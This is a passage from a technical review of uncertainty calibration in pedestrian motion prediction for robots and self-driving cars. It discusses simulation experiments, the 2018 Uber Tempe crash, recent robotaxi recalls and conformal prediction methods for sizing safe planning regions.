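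In this experiment the covariance did affect the planner through the risk limit, but some of the extra collisions may come from how the planner computes risk. Like the small robot's planner, it multiplies the predicted density by an area, an approximation that fails when the spread is small. With a stated spread of 0.2 m, the rule lets the vehicle's centre come within about 0.8 m of the predicted position, although vehicle and pedestrian touch at 1.3 m. An exact calculation might have avoided some collisions even with the narrow regions. The test also doesn't show the effect of good calibration, because the wider predictor's regions were too wide, with 83% of positions falling inside one standard deviation instead of 39%.

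Golchoubian and colleagues also trained a driving policy in the simulator by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. They report 40% fewer collisions when the policy used the wider covariances than when it used predicted positions alone, but with so few test runs, the difference is one or two collisions. They list the replayed pedestrians as a limitation. The recorded pedestrians had reacted to a human driver, who hit nobody, and could not react when the simulated vehicle drove differently.

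### Covariances shrunk and inflated on purpose

Serfling and colleagues changed the predictor's stated uncertainty directly, without changing its prediction method. In their simulation, a small wheeled robot travels 36 m along a corridor 6 m wide at up to 1 m/s while people walk past it or cross in front of it. The pedestrians react to the robot only as they would to any other object. The team tested three levels of crowding and ran each setting at least 100 times.

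The experiments made predictions overconfident by reducing the initial standard deviation of a pedestrian's position from the default 10 cm to 1 cm. They made predictions underconfident by raising it to 22 cm and multiplying the predicted covariance by 1.2. If that factor applies at each of the 40 prediction steps, it makes the standard deviation 38 times as large by the end of the two-second prediction. The experiments also made the robot's estimate of its own position overconfident or underconfident. A comparison with the chi-squared curve confirmed that the settings had the intended effect.

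The table shows the results for the most crowded scene. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal area, and contact means the centres of the robot and a pedestrian are less than 0.8 m apart.

| Pedestrian prediction | Robot's own position | Successful runs | Average predicted risk | Time steps with contact | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 87.7% | 0.09% | 4.82% | 47.3 s |
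| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47.3% | 0.04% | 5.31% | 46.7 s |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95.4% | 1.59% | 4.06% | 56.9 s |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67.3% | 0.76% | 4.83% | 47.1 s |

When both estimates were overconfident, contact was more than fifty times as frequent as the planner predicted. The log loss, which measures the error in individual predictions, averaged 1.04 per time step. That is about 22 per step with contact, which corresponds to a predicted risk of less than one in a billion. Predicting a 4.8% risk at every step would have given a loss of 0.19. The lowest loss in this scene was 0.13, with underconfident pedestrian predictions and an overconfident position estimate.

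Even that setting underestimated contact, predicting 1.59% against an actual 4.06%, probably because the planner's calculation covers too small an area. According to the formulas in the paper, the planner calculates the probability that a pedestrian's centre is inside a square around the robot with sides of 0.8 m. But a pedestrian counts as a contact anywhere within 0.8 m of the robot's centre, an area about three times as large. Someone 0.7 m away is a contact but is outside the square, so even perfect covariances would have produced risks that were too low. This could explain the whole gap in the best setting, but not a fifty-fold gap.

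Inflating the pedestrian covariance raised the success rate for both types of miscalibration in the robot's own position, from 87.7% to 95.4% in the first case and from 47.3% to 67.3% in the second. It also reduced contact slightly. The robot took 20% longer in the first case, but its travel time hardly changed in the second. The contact figures are averages over successful runs only, so they exclude more than half the runs in the worst setting.

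### Was it probability dilution?

Success fell from 95.4% to 67.3%, which Serfling and colleagues attribute to probability dilution caused by inflating both covariances. Consistent with this, the average predicted risk fell by about half, from 1.59% to 0.76%, and average speed rose from 0.72 to 0.80 m/s.

However, when the pedestrian predictions were overconfident, inflating the uncertainty about the robot's position caused an even larger drop, from 87.7% to 47.3%. Inflating both covariances therefore can't be the general explanation. It is also unlikely that uncertainty about the robot's position caused the drop by diluting the predicted risk. That risk did fall, from 0.09% to 0.04%, but even 0.09% could hardly have restrained the robot, and its average speed stayed at 0.80 m/s.

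The robot may have lost track of where it was. Serfling and colleagues changed the uncertainty by altering the noise settings of the localisation filter, which can change the estimated position as well as its covariance. The corridor has no landmarks to correct an error. A robot with a poor position estimate can miss the goal, or steer around people in the wrong place, even without dilution. The default setting fits this explanation, because its filter noise and its 78.0% success rate both lay between the two extremes. The published results don't separate the two explanations, so they are weak evidence that dilution causes failures in practice, even though the mathematics shows that it can.

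The experiment also has no setting known to be calibrated. Serfling and colleagues call the default setting untuned, and in the most crowded scene it did worse than the setting in which both estimates were overconfident.

The paper is also unclear about how strictly the planner limited risk. One formula sets the maximum probability of collision at 5%, while another rejects a path only if its risk exceeds 95%. Under the second rule, the limit would almost never apply, and the predicted risk would affect the robot only as a penalty when the planner compared paths.

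Overconfidence did little harm in the less crowded scenes. In the sparsest one, all four settings succeeded in 98% or 99% of runs, and the setting with both estimates overconfident had the shortest travel time. Inflating only the pedestrian covariance increased that time from 43 to 58 seconds and left contact about the same, at 1.6% of time steps instead of 1.4%. In the middle scene, the setting with both estimates overconfident succeeded in 99.1% of runs, slightly more than any other. Inflating only the pedestrian covariance reduced contact from 3.1% to 2.5% but added 16 seconds of travel time. Large regions mostly slow the robot when there are few people to avoid, and help when it has to pass close to many.

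### Experiments with other vehicles

Shah and colleagues tested resized covariances in closed loop with a car, but it had to avoid other vehicles, not pedestrians. When they reduced the HAICU predictor's covariances to a quarter of their original size, which halves the predicted spread, the car made 70% of the human driver's progress instead of 60%. The average time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds, as expected if the car drives closer to other vehicles.

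Doubling the covariances should have increased the time to collision, but reduced it to 1.83 seconds. Dilution can't explain this, because the forbidden area in this planner always grows with the covariance. The standard errors are about 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, so neither this change nor the one from shrinking the covariances is clearly distinguishable from chance. Shah and colleagues do not report collision rates. Their overall score rose when the covariances shrank, but it measures progress as well as safety, so the rise doesn't show that smaller forbidden areas were safer.

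An older paper, *CCTR* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), seems to show a much larger benefit, reporting that calibration improved motion planning by 17% to 46%. Its method adds a penalty during training when the predicted variance differs from the squared error. A second network then rescales each prediction according to factors such as speed and the number of nearby cars. It rescales predictions individually because, although the predictors were overconfident overall, about 14% of predictions were underconfident, and a single factor would have further enlarged uncertainty regions that were already too large.

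The 46% and 17% measure how much closer the planned path came to the path a human driver had taken. For one predictor and planner, the average distance between the two paths fell from 8.6 m to 4.6 m, a 46% improvement. The best competing calibration method reached 5.5 m, so the improvement over that method was 17%. With a planner that learns from human driving, the improvements were 38% and 7%. The car never carried out any of these plans, and the predictions were for surrounding vehicles.

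Closeness to a human path is a poor measure of safety. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares plans from closed-loop simulations that ended in a collision with plans from simulations that the car completed. The median distance from the human path was 1.2 m for plans that led to collisions and 2.0 m for plans from completed simulations.

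In Cao and colleagues' results, planning also didn't improve in proportion to calibration. Rescaling all variances by one factor reduced the average calibration error by only 2%, from 0.157 to 0.154, but brought the planned path 22% closer to the human one. The full method still left a calibration error of 0.134. The planner treated an ellipse based on the predicted variance as the area where another vehicle might be, so enlarging the ellipse could change the path considerably even while the predictions stayed badly calibrated.

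### Simulated street pedestrians

A calibration test for self-driving cars on streets would need simulated pedestrians who respond to the car, and common simulators model such responses poorly. *CoPlanner* (2025) reports that in nuPlan, which Shah and colleagues used, other road users either replay recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model. That model describes how one car follows another, so it doesn't cover a person deciding whether to cross.

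*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) found that the built-in pedestrians in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, walk mostly straight and hardly respond to an approaching car. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compared them with pedestrians designed to behave more like people, in the same environment, and found collision rates of 23.3% with CARLA's pedestrians and 7.5% with the new ones. Changing the pedestrians made far more difference than changing the training loss did on ETH and UCY, where the overall collision rate fell from 15.7% to 13.1%. A simulated collision rate can't be taken as the rate on real streets unless the simulated pedestrians have been checked against real behaviour.

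*HABIT* (2025) extends the CARLA driving simulator with pedestrians who wait on the pavement and may start to cross depending on the car's distance and direction. An experimenter could use such a simulator to vary only the covariance of the predictions while keeping the predicted positions, the planner and the pedestrians the same. No such test with a car at road speed appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

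Pedestrians' reactions to the car also complicate calibration. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that other road users change their behaviour when a planner becomes more cautious, so errors measured with the old planner may no longer apply. Experiments that replay recorded pedestrians don't show this effect. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) accordingly does not extend its guarantee from recorded data to closed-loop driving, which would require calibrating the complete system as it drives.

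*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes how difficult it is to study near-collisions in tests with real people while guaranteeing that no collision happens. The experiment's setting therefore had to be artificial, whereas earlier virtual reality versions allowed more realistic movement.

### From a small robot to a car

The effect should have the same direction in cars, because a planner given too small a covariance underestimates risk whatever the size of the vehicle. Wider regions around pedestrians were also associated with fewer collisions in the Hamburg simulation, although the difference was only about two runs, and with less contact in the crowded corridor.

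The size of the effect in robot experiments doesn't carry over to cars, mainly because a small robot can correct its mistakes much later than a car can. At 1 m/s, a robot that brakes at an assumed 2 m/s² stops in half a second and a quarter of a metre. A car at 50 km/h needs about 2.4 seconds and 19 m, including the delay before the brakes act. The robot can therefore rely on predictions for the next half second, when the pedestrian has hardly moved, while the car has to act on predictions more than two seconds ahead, further than those in Serfling and colleagues' corridor experiment extended. Overconfidence that appears only late in the predicted period, as in the network that Postnikov and colleagues tested, would matter more for a car, so the robot experiments may underestimate the harm that overconfidence does at road speed.

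However, a car usually passes fewer people at once than the robots did, so overconfidence may do less harm on the road. In the corridor, it did little harm when there were few pedestrians. Freezing and dilution should also be less common on a quiet street than in a crowd.

But a few hundred runs can't show that overconfidence is harmless on such a street. A vehicle that completes 100 independent runs without a collision could still have a true collision rate of 3% per run. That would be far too high for a car that passes thousands of pedestrians, and a rate low enough for road use could increase tenfold without any of these experiments detecting it.

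## When a pedestrian does something the prediction ruled out

A pedestrian can end up outside the prediction region because the predicted covariance was too small, because the predictor had no path for what the person did, or because the car never detected them. Engineers can easily enlarge the covariance, but this doesn't help equally in all three cases.

### Unlikely positions, missing behaviours and undetected people

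Suppose a predictor expects a man to keep walking along the pavement, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m towards or away from the road. He steps around a bin and ends up 1.5 m closer to the road than predicted. That is 3.75 standard deviations, and the predicted probability of his being at least that close to the road was about 1 in 11,000. The predictor was still right that he would keep walking along the pavement. If such misses happen more often than it predicts, a larger covariance helps. Doubling the standard deviation raises the predicted probability to 3%, so a planner with a 1% limit on that probability would leave him room.

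Suppose the man turns and crosses the road, but the predictor only includes paths along the pavement. Three seconds later he is 4 m from the predicted position, or ten standard deviations. Doubling the spread still leaves him five standard deviations away, with a predicted probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. Raising that probability to 1% would require a standard deviation of 1.7 m. If the spread were the same in every direction, the 95% region would then be a circle with a radius of 4.2 m. Because the predictor can't distinguish this man from the people who will walk on, it would have to draw the same circle around all of them, and the car could hardly use the street.

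Some predictors give exactly zero probability to any behaviour they don't include. If a predictor uses a list of goals that doesn't include crossing at this spot, it produces no crossing path, so engineers have no covariance to enlarge and must add crossing as a possible behaviour. Once a mixture of Gaussians gives crossing a 2% probability, a planner with a 1% limit has to account for it.

No change to the covariance can protect a person the car has not detected, because the car has made no prediction about them. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stationary, empty robotaxi operated by Zoox and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox told the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the software could lose track of someone lying right next to the car when the car was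 stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). Only better detection, or a rule that keeps the car still after such an impact, could have helped the rider.

### What a planner does when the probability is zero

By default, a planner ignores any outcome with a predicted probability of zero. The outcome doesn't put any area off-limits or add to the collision probability in a chance constraint. A planner that weighs each possible harm by its probability multiplies this one by zero, so even a fatal collision doesn't affect the choice of path. The car doesn't slow down or leave extra room in case the prediction is wrong. A very small probability has almost the same effect, because a one-in-a-million chance of crossing is far below a 1% limit on collision probability.

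The car's plan changes only when a new observation changes the prediction, and how soon that happens depends on the predictor. If it extends a person's current motion, the predicted region moves into the road within an update or two of her first steps. If it chooses among goals and has none on the far side of the road, it may keep predicting that she will stop or turn back until her measured position is in the car's path. For a woman who starts 4 m from that path and walks at 1.5 m/s, the difference can be up to 2.7 seconds. At 50 km/h the car covers 37 m in that time, nearly twice the distance it needs to stop.

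Giving a behaviour zero probability is worse than giving it a small one because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, works by multiplication. It multiplies the odds of a behaviour by how many times as likely the new observation is under that behaviour as under the alternative. Suppose each new position is 20 times as likely if the woman is crossing as it is if she is walking on. If crossing starts at 1%, it rises to 17% after one observation and 80% after two, which takes 0.8 seconds at one observation every 0.4 seconds. If it starts at one in a million, it takes five observations, or 2 seconds, to reach 76%. If it starts at zero, it stays at zero however many steps she takes into the road.

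### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The street lights were on and the road was dry. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

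The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away, and tracked her until it hit her. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and its predictions depended heavily on how it classified objects. The system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It then generated possible paths for an object from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to follow the lane.

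When the system reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary, so it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still use their measured velocity to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

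| Time before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | Static |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car's lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
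| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of the predicted paths crossed the car's. Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the evidence that she was moving and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the system gave her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, beside the car.

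At 1.5 seconds, she was partly in the car's lane. The system classified her as "other" again, predicted that she would stay there, and planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the planned path led towards where she was heading. By 1.2 seconds, the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency.

Uber had defined an emergency as any situation where the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or changing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on jerk, which makes braking smoother). In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real, or until the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the system would brake as hard as the limits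 allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the collision. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

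### Which errors were prediction errors

The wrong classifications were errors of perception, and Uber's prediction rules turned them into wrong paths. A rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements shows that even a constant-velocity model would have predicted the crossing if the system had kept the woman's earlier positions. Judging by the lane widths, she walked about 3 m between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before the impact, or about 1.75 m/s. At that speed, she would cross the 4.1 m left lane in about 2.4 seconds and enter the car's lane roughly 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is when the lidar detected her partly in it.

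A larger covariance would have been a poor substitute for that history. Suppose the path predicted at 3.9 seconds ran along the middle of the left lane. The prediction would have needed a sideways standard deviation of 0.9 m to give her even a 1% chance of being in the car's lane. A planner with a 1% limit could hardly have driven beside other traffic if the predictions for every vehicle in the left lane had that much spread.

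The response design included the second without braking, the limits on braking, and the decision not to brake merely to soften an impact. It also included Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system active, assuming ideal sensors and varying how the woman walked. In 17 of them, the car slowed down enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

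The wrong predictions delayed the system's recognition of the emergency until it was too late for gentle braking, and its jerk limit then prevented most of the harder braking that was still possible. The car was about 21 m from the pedestrian by then. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which was longer than the time left. Even if it had started braking immediately within its limits, it would have hit her at about 36 mph (58 km/h), calculated from the speeds in the table. With the 20 m/s³ jerk limit that Uber adopted later, the impact would have been at about 25 mph (40 km/h).

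### What the NTSB attributed to the operator and to Uber

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone was distracting her. Her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

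The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB also listed two contributing factors outside Uber: the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

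The wrong path prediction appears in a separate finding, rather than in the statement of probable cause. That finding was that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its system's known limits, including its inability to classify this pedestrian correctly and predict her path. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its training prepared operators for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

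### The chance to stop at 3.9 seconds

The woman had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car was 243 feet (about 74 m) from the point where it hit her. The car could have stopped well before that point without exceeding Uber's braking limits. This is a calculation from the published figures, not an NTSB finding, and it assumes the brakes respond as soon as the system commands them.

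The car was travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20.0 m/s. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, it reaches a deceleration of 7 m/s² after 1.4 seconds. In that time it travels

20.0 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.7 m

and slows to

20.0 − 5 × 1.4²/2 = 15.1 m/s.

Braking at a constant 7 m/s², it needs another 15.1²/(2 × 7) = 16.3 m to stop. The total is about 42 m, which leaves 32 m to spare.

At 20 m/s, the car covers those 32 m in 1.6 seconds, so it could have started braking as late as 2.3 seconds before the impact and still stopped in time. When the system first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was still about 48 m away. A correct prediction at that moment would have been enough if the planner had acted on it within 0.3 seconds.

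The car could have avoided the crash without harder braking or earlier detection if, at 3.9 seconds, the system had predicted a realistic chance that the woman would keep walking in the same direction. Instead, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, a path that did not require its planner to slow the car.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then, it had changed the prediction rules so that the system used all of an object's earlier positions even when the object's classification changed. It had also added crossing the road away from a crosswalk to a pedestrian's possible goals. These changes addressed the lost history and the missing behaviour without relying on a larger covariance.

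Uber also removed the one-second delay and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The new system braked in an emergency even if it could only make the impact less severe, and Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on. Test cars again carried two people, and a camera monitored whether the person in the driver's seat was watching the road.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian from about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross, started braking more than 4 seconds before that impact, and avoided her. The simulation doesn't show how well the new prediction rules work when the classification is wrong, because the software classified her correctly.

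Uber said that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so its experience there was weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Zoox issued a recall in May 2025, a month after one of its empty robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the defect to an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph. If another vehicle crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could predict that it would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi based its path on that prediction and might then be unable to respond in time.

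In the Zoox case, as in Tempe, the planner had relied on one behaviour and was not ready for another. But the other road user was a car, not a pedestrian, and it stopped when it was predicted to keep moving. Zoox did not publish the probability its software had given to the car stopping, or explain whether the update widened the prediction or changed the predicted path. NHTSA's summary of the recall calls the prediction inaccurate but doesn't mention its confidence.

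Prediction played a less direct part in a Waymo recall of 3,067 vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. This began after an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations. Its remedy changed the car's response so that the software no longer put moving out of the way ahead of waiting for the bus. Waymo mentioned no correction to the prediction method.

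The remedy may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. According to The Machine Record, an online registry of such cases, NHTSA said that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy.

When a safety filing mentions confidence, it may mean confidence in the car's own manoeuvre rather than in a prediction about another road user. Avride, which tests self-driving cars with an operator on board, wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". The company didn't report what the software had predicted for the vehicles in the next lane, and its updates restricted the car's own lane changes.

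The opposite error, reacting to a collision that was not going to happen, can also hurt people. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test cars that had braked too hard. According to Zoox, one car had braked for a cyclist beside it, and the other had wrongly anticipated a collision with the motorcycle itself. In its investigation, NHTSA linked Zoox's vehicles to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. These collisions show that Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, although the one-second delay it added because of that worry was dangerous.

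Zoox, Waymo and Avride filed at least ten recalls of self-driving software in 2025 and 2026, and none described the defect as a wrong prediction of a pedestrian's path. Some of the defects had little to do with other road users' paths. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily, and another Zoox recall, which NHTSA summarised in 2026, covers a failure to detect heavy smoke. This doesn't show that wrong predictions about pedestrians are rare, because a recall is limited to a defect that a company has identified and decided to report, and the explanation can be very short.

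Waymo gave no cause in the cause section of its school bus filing, although it explained the behaviour elsewhere in the form. It also gave no cause in its reports on collisions with gates and chains (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*), flooded roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) or motorway construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause for the January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica.

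Public records rarely show the size of the predicted region. The standard recall form has sections for the defect, its cause, the safety risk and the remedy, but none for the predicted probabilities or spread. Neither Zoox's filing on the Las Vegas collision nor Waymo's on school buses includes them. The NTSB's table for Tempe is unusually detailed, but it lists classifications and predicted paths without probabilities or covariances. It shows that the predicted paths were wrong, but outsiders can't use it to calculate how much probability, if any, the system gave to the woman walking into the car's lane.

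## Setting the size of regions from measured errors

Conformal prediction sets the size of a region from measured errors rather than from the predictor's own estimate of spread. It works with any predictor, even one that outputs a single path, and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. The training loss of Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues is also designed to produce regions of the right size, but it offers no guarantee for new pedestrians.

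### Split conformal prediction

Engineers first set aside recordings of n pedestrians that they did not use for training. They run the finished predictor on each one and record its error, which is the distance between the predicted and true positions at, say, two seconds ahead. They then sort the errors from smallest to largest and choose δ, the share of misses they will accept. The radius of the region is the error of rank

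⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.1 m, every new two-second prediction gets a circle with a radius of 1.1 m.

The circle will contain a new pedestrian with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This guarantee assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases was equally likely. Independent draws from the same population meet this condition.

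If the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, there is a 5% probability that it exceeds the 95th smallest old error, because it must be one of the five largest to do so. This doesn't depend on how large the errors are, so it holds for a bad predictor as well as a good one. Using errors from people the network could not have memorised also removes the effect of overfitting on the size of the region.

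If n is too small, the rank is higher than the number of errors, and the radius is infinite. With 18 cases and δ = 0.05, for example, the rank is 19 but there are only 18 errors.

The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but in practice they collect only one. About one calibration set in twenty gives a real coverage below 91% if it has 99 cases, or below about 94% if it has 999. Binny and Dixit therefore use a stricter version of the guarantee that allows for such a set.

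### From a radius to a safe plan

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use these radii in a model predictive control planner. If the car must stay at least ε from a pedestrian and the radius is C, the planner keeps the car at least ε + C from the predicted position. As long as the prediction error is no larger than C, the car's actual distance from the pedestrian is at least ε.

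For a run to be safe, this must hold at every moment. Lindemann and colleagues divide the accepted risk equally among the moments, using the same sum rule as Du Toit and Burdick. For a total risk of 5% over 12 moments, each moment gets about 0.42%. The radius is then finite only if (n + 1) × 0.05/12 is at least 1, where n is the number of calibration cases, so the engineers need at least 239 cases. With exactly 239, the radius at each moment is the largest error they measured at that moment.

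For several pedestrians, the regions can be sized using the largest prediction error among them in each run, so that they contain everyone at once. This also protects against a planner's tendency to pick the gap whose width it has overestimated. If all the regions contain their pedestrians at once in 95% of runs, any path that stays clear of the regions is safe in those runs, however the planner chose it.

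Lindemann and colleagues tested the planner at a simulated intersection in CARLA, where four pedestrians walked between random points at random speeds. The car came too close in one of 100 runs, within the limit of 5%. The test departed from the theorem in several ways. Each run had 60 planning steps, but they divided the 5% among only 30 because calibration data were scarce, so by the same rule the radii support a limit of 10% for a whole run. The planner also used the smallest radius calculated for each look-ahead time, and it could relax the distance rule when no path satisfied it. One violation in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%, so the result is consistent with both the 5% and 10% limits.

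Dividing the risk makes the regions larger than necessary, because errors at neighbouring moments usually occur together. In a second test by Lindemann and colleagues, with three simulated pedestrians, the regions contained the pedestrians throughout 498 of 500 paths, when 475 would have been enough.

### One error for the whole path

In *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024) give each calibration path a single score, so they don't have to divide the risk. They divide the path's error at each moment by the largest error at that moment in the training data, which keeps late predictions from dominating, and use the largest result as the score. The usual rank rule then gives one factor that scales the regions at all moments. With δ = 0.05, a finite radius requires only 19 calibration paths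 instead of 239.

In their simulation with a 10% risk, the regions contained 973 of 1,000 test paths, compared with 984 when the risk was divided. The regions were smaller than with the divided risk, but they still contained 97.3% of the paths, when this method should give almost exactly 90%. Either the test paths were easier to predict than the calibration paths, or the count included only some of the predictions used to calculate the score. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses the same kind of score for a vehicle's own motion, including the path of its trailer.

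The guarantees of Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the planner can find an acceptable path at every step. Stamouli and colleagues show a run in which the planner had no solution because the robot's goal, which was outside the predicted region at the start, was inside the updated region two steps later. Their own planner instead accepts a position if it is outside any one of the regions issued so far for that moment. This is safe because, with the stated probability, the person is inside all of those regions.

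Both ways of combining moments need impractically many calibration runs when the risk limit is very small. Limiting the risk to one in a million per run would take 999,999 calibration runs with a single score per path, and about 12 million if the risk is divided among 12 moments.

### Circles and ellipses

A circle covers more area than necessary when the spread is longer than it is wide. With standard deviations of 0.8 m along and 0.3 m across, a 95% circle has a radius of 1.60 m and an area of 8.0 m². The 95% ellipse has an area of 4.5 m² and extends only 0.73 m to each side, so a car driving alongside the pavement could pass almost 0.9 m closer at the same coverage.

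Conformal prediction produces an ellipse if the recorded error is the Mahalanobis distance instead of the distance in metres. The predicted covariance determines the ellipse's shape and orientation, and the ranked errors determine its scale. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies such ellipses to robots moving through crowds.

If a predictor's standard deviations are all half what they should be, every Mahalanobis distance doubles, and the scaled ellipse is exactly right. But the method can't correct a covariance that is too small for some pedestrians and too large for others, because it scales every ellipse by the same factor.

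*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) applied the method to two predictors of vehicle motion on German motorways. With a target of 95%, coverage was 95.4% for one and 95.7% for the other. When coverage is fixed, a more accurate predictor has smaller regions. The first predictor had an average error of 0.44 m, compared with 0.54 m for the second, and its regions were 19% narrower.

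Planners with a chance constraint need a probability distribution as well as a region. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) converts the region's radius into a circular Gaussian, scaled so that the chosen share of its probability lies within that radius. For a 95% region, the standard deviation is the radius divided by 2.45. The Gaussian is then right at 95%, but if real errors have heavier tails, it still understates the risk at 99.9%.

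### Separate calibration for each situation

The conformal guarantee applies on average across all the situations in the calibration data. Like a pooled coverage test, it can hold even if the regions miss most people standing at the kerb.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but this requires much more data. If the planner divides a 5% risk among 12 moments, engineers need 239 pedestrians from each group. If one pedestrian in twenty is at the kerb, they need data on about 4,780 pedestrians to get 239 at the kerb.

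Yang and colleagues' planner shows how a system can create such groups by accident. It sends the people who pose the greatest risk to its most accurate predictor and the rest to predictors that need less computation. The planner sets each predictor's radius using the whole calibration set, but on the road each predictor handles a selected group, for which its errors may be larger or smaller than average.

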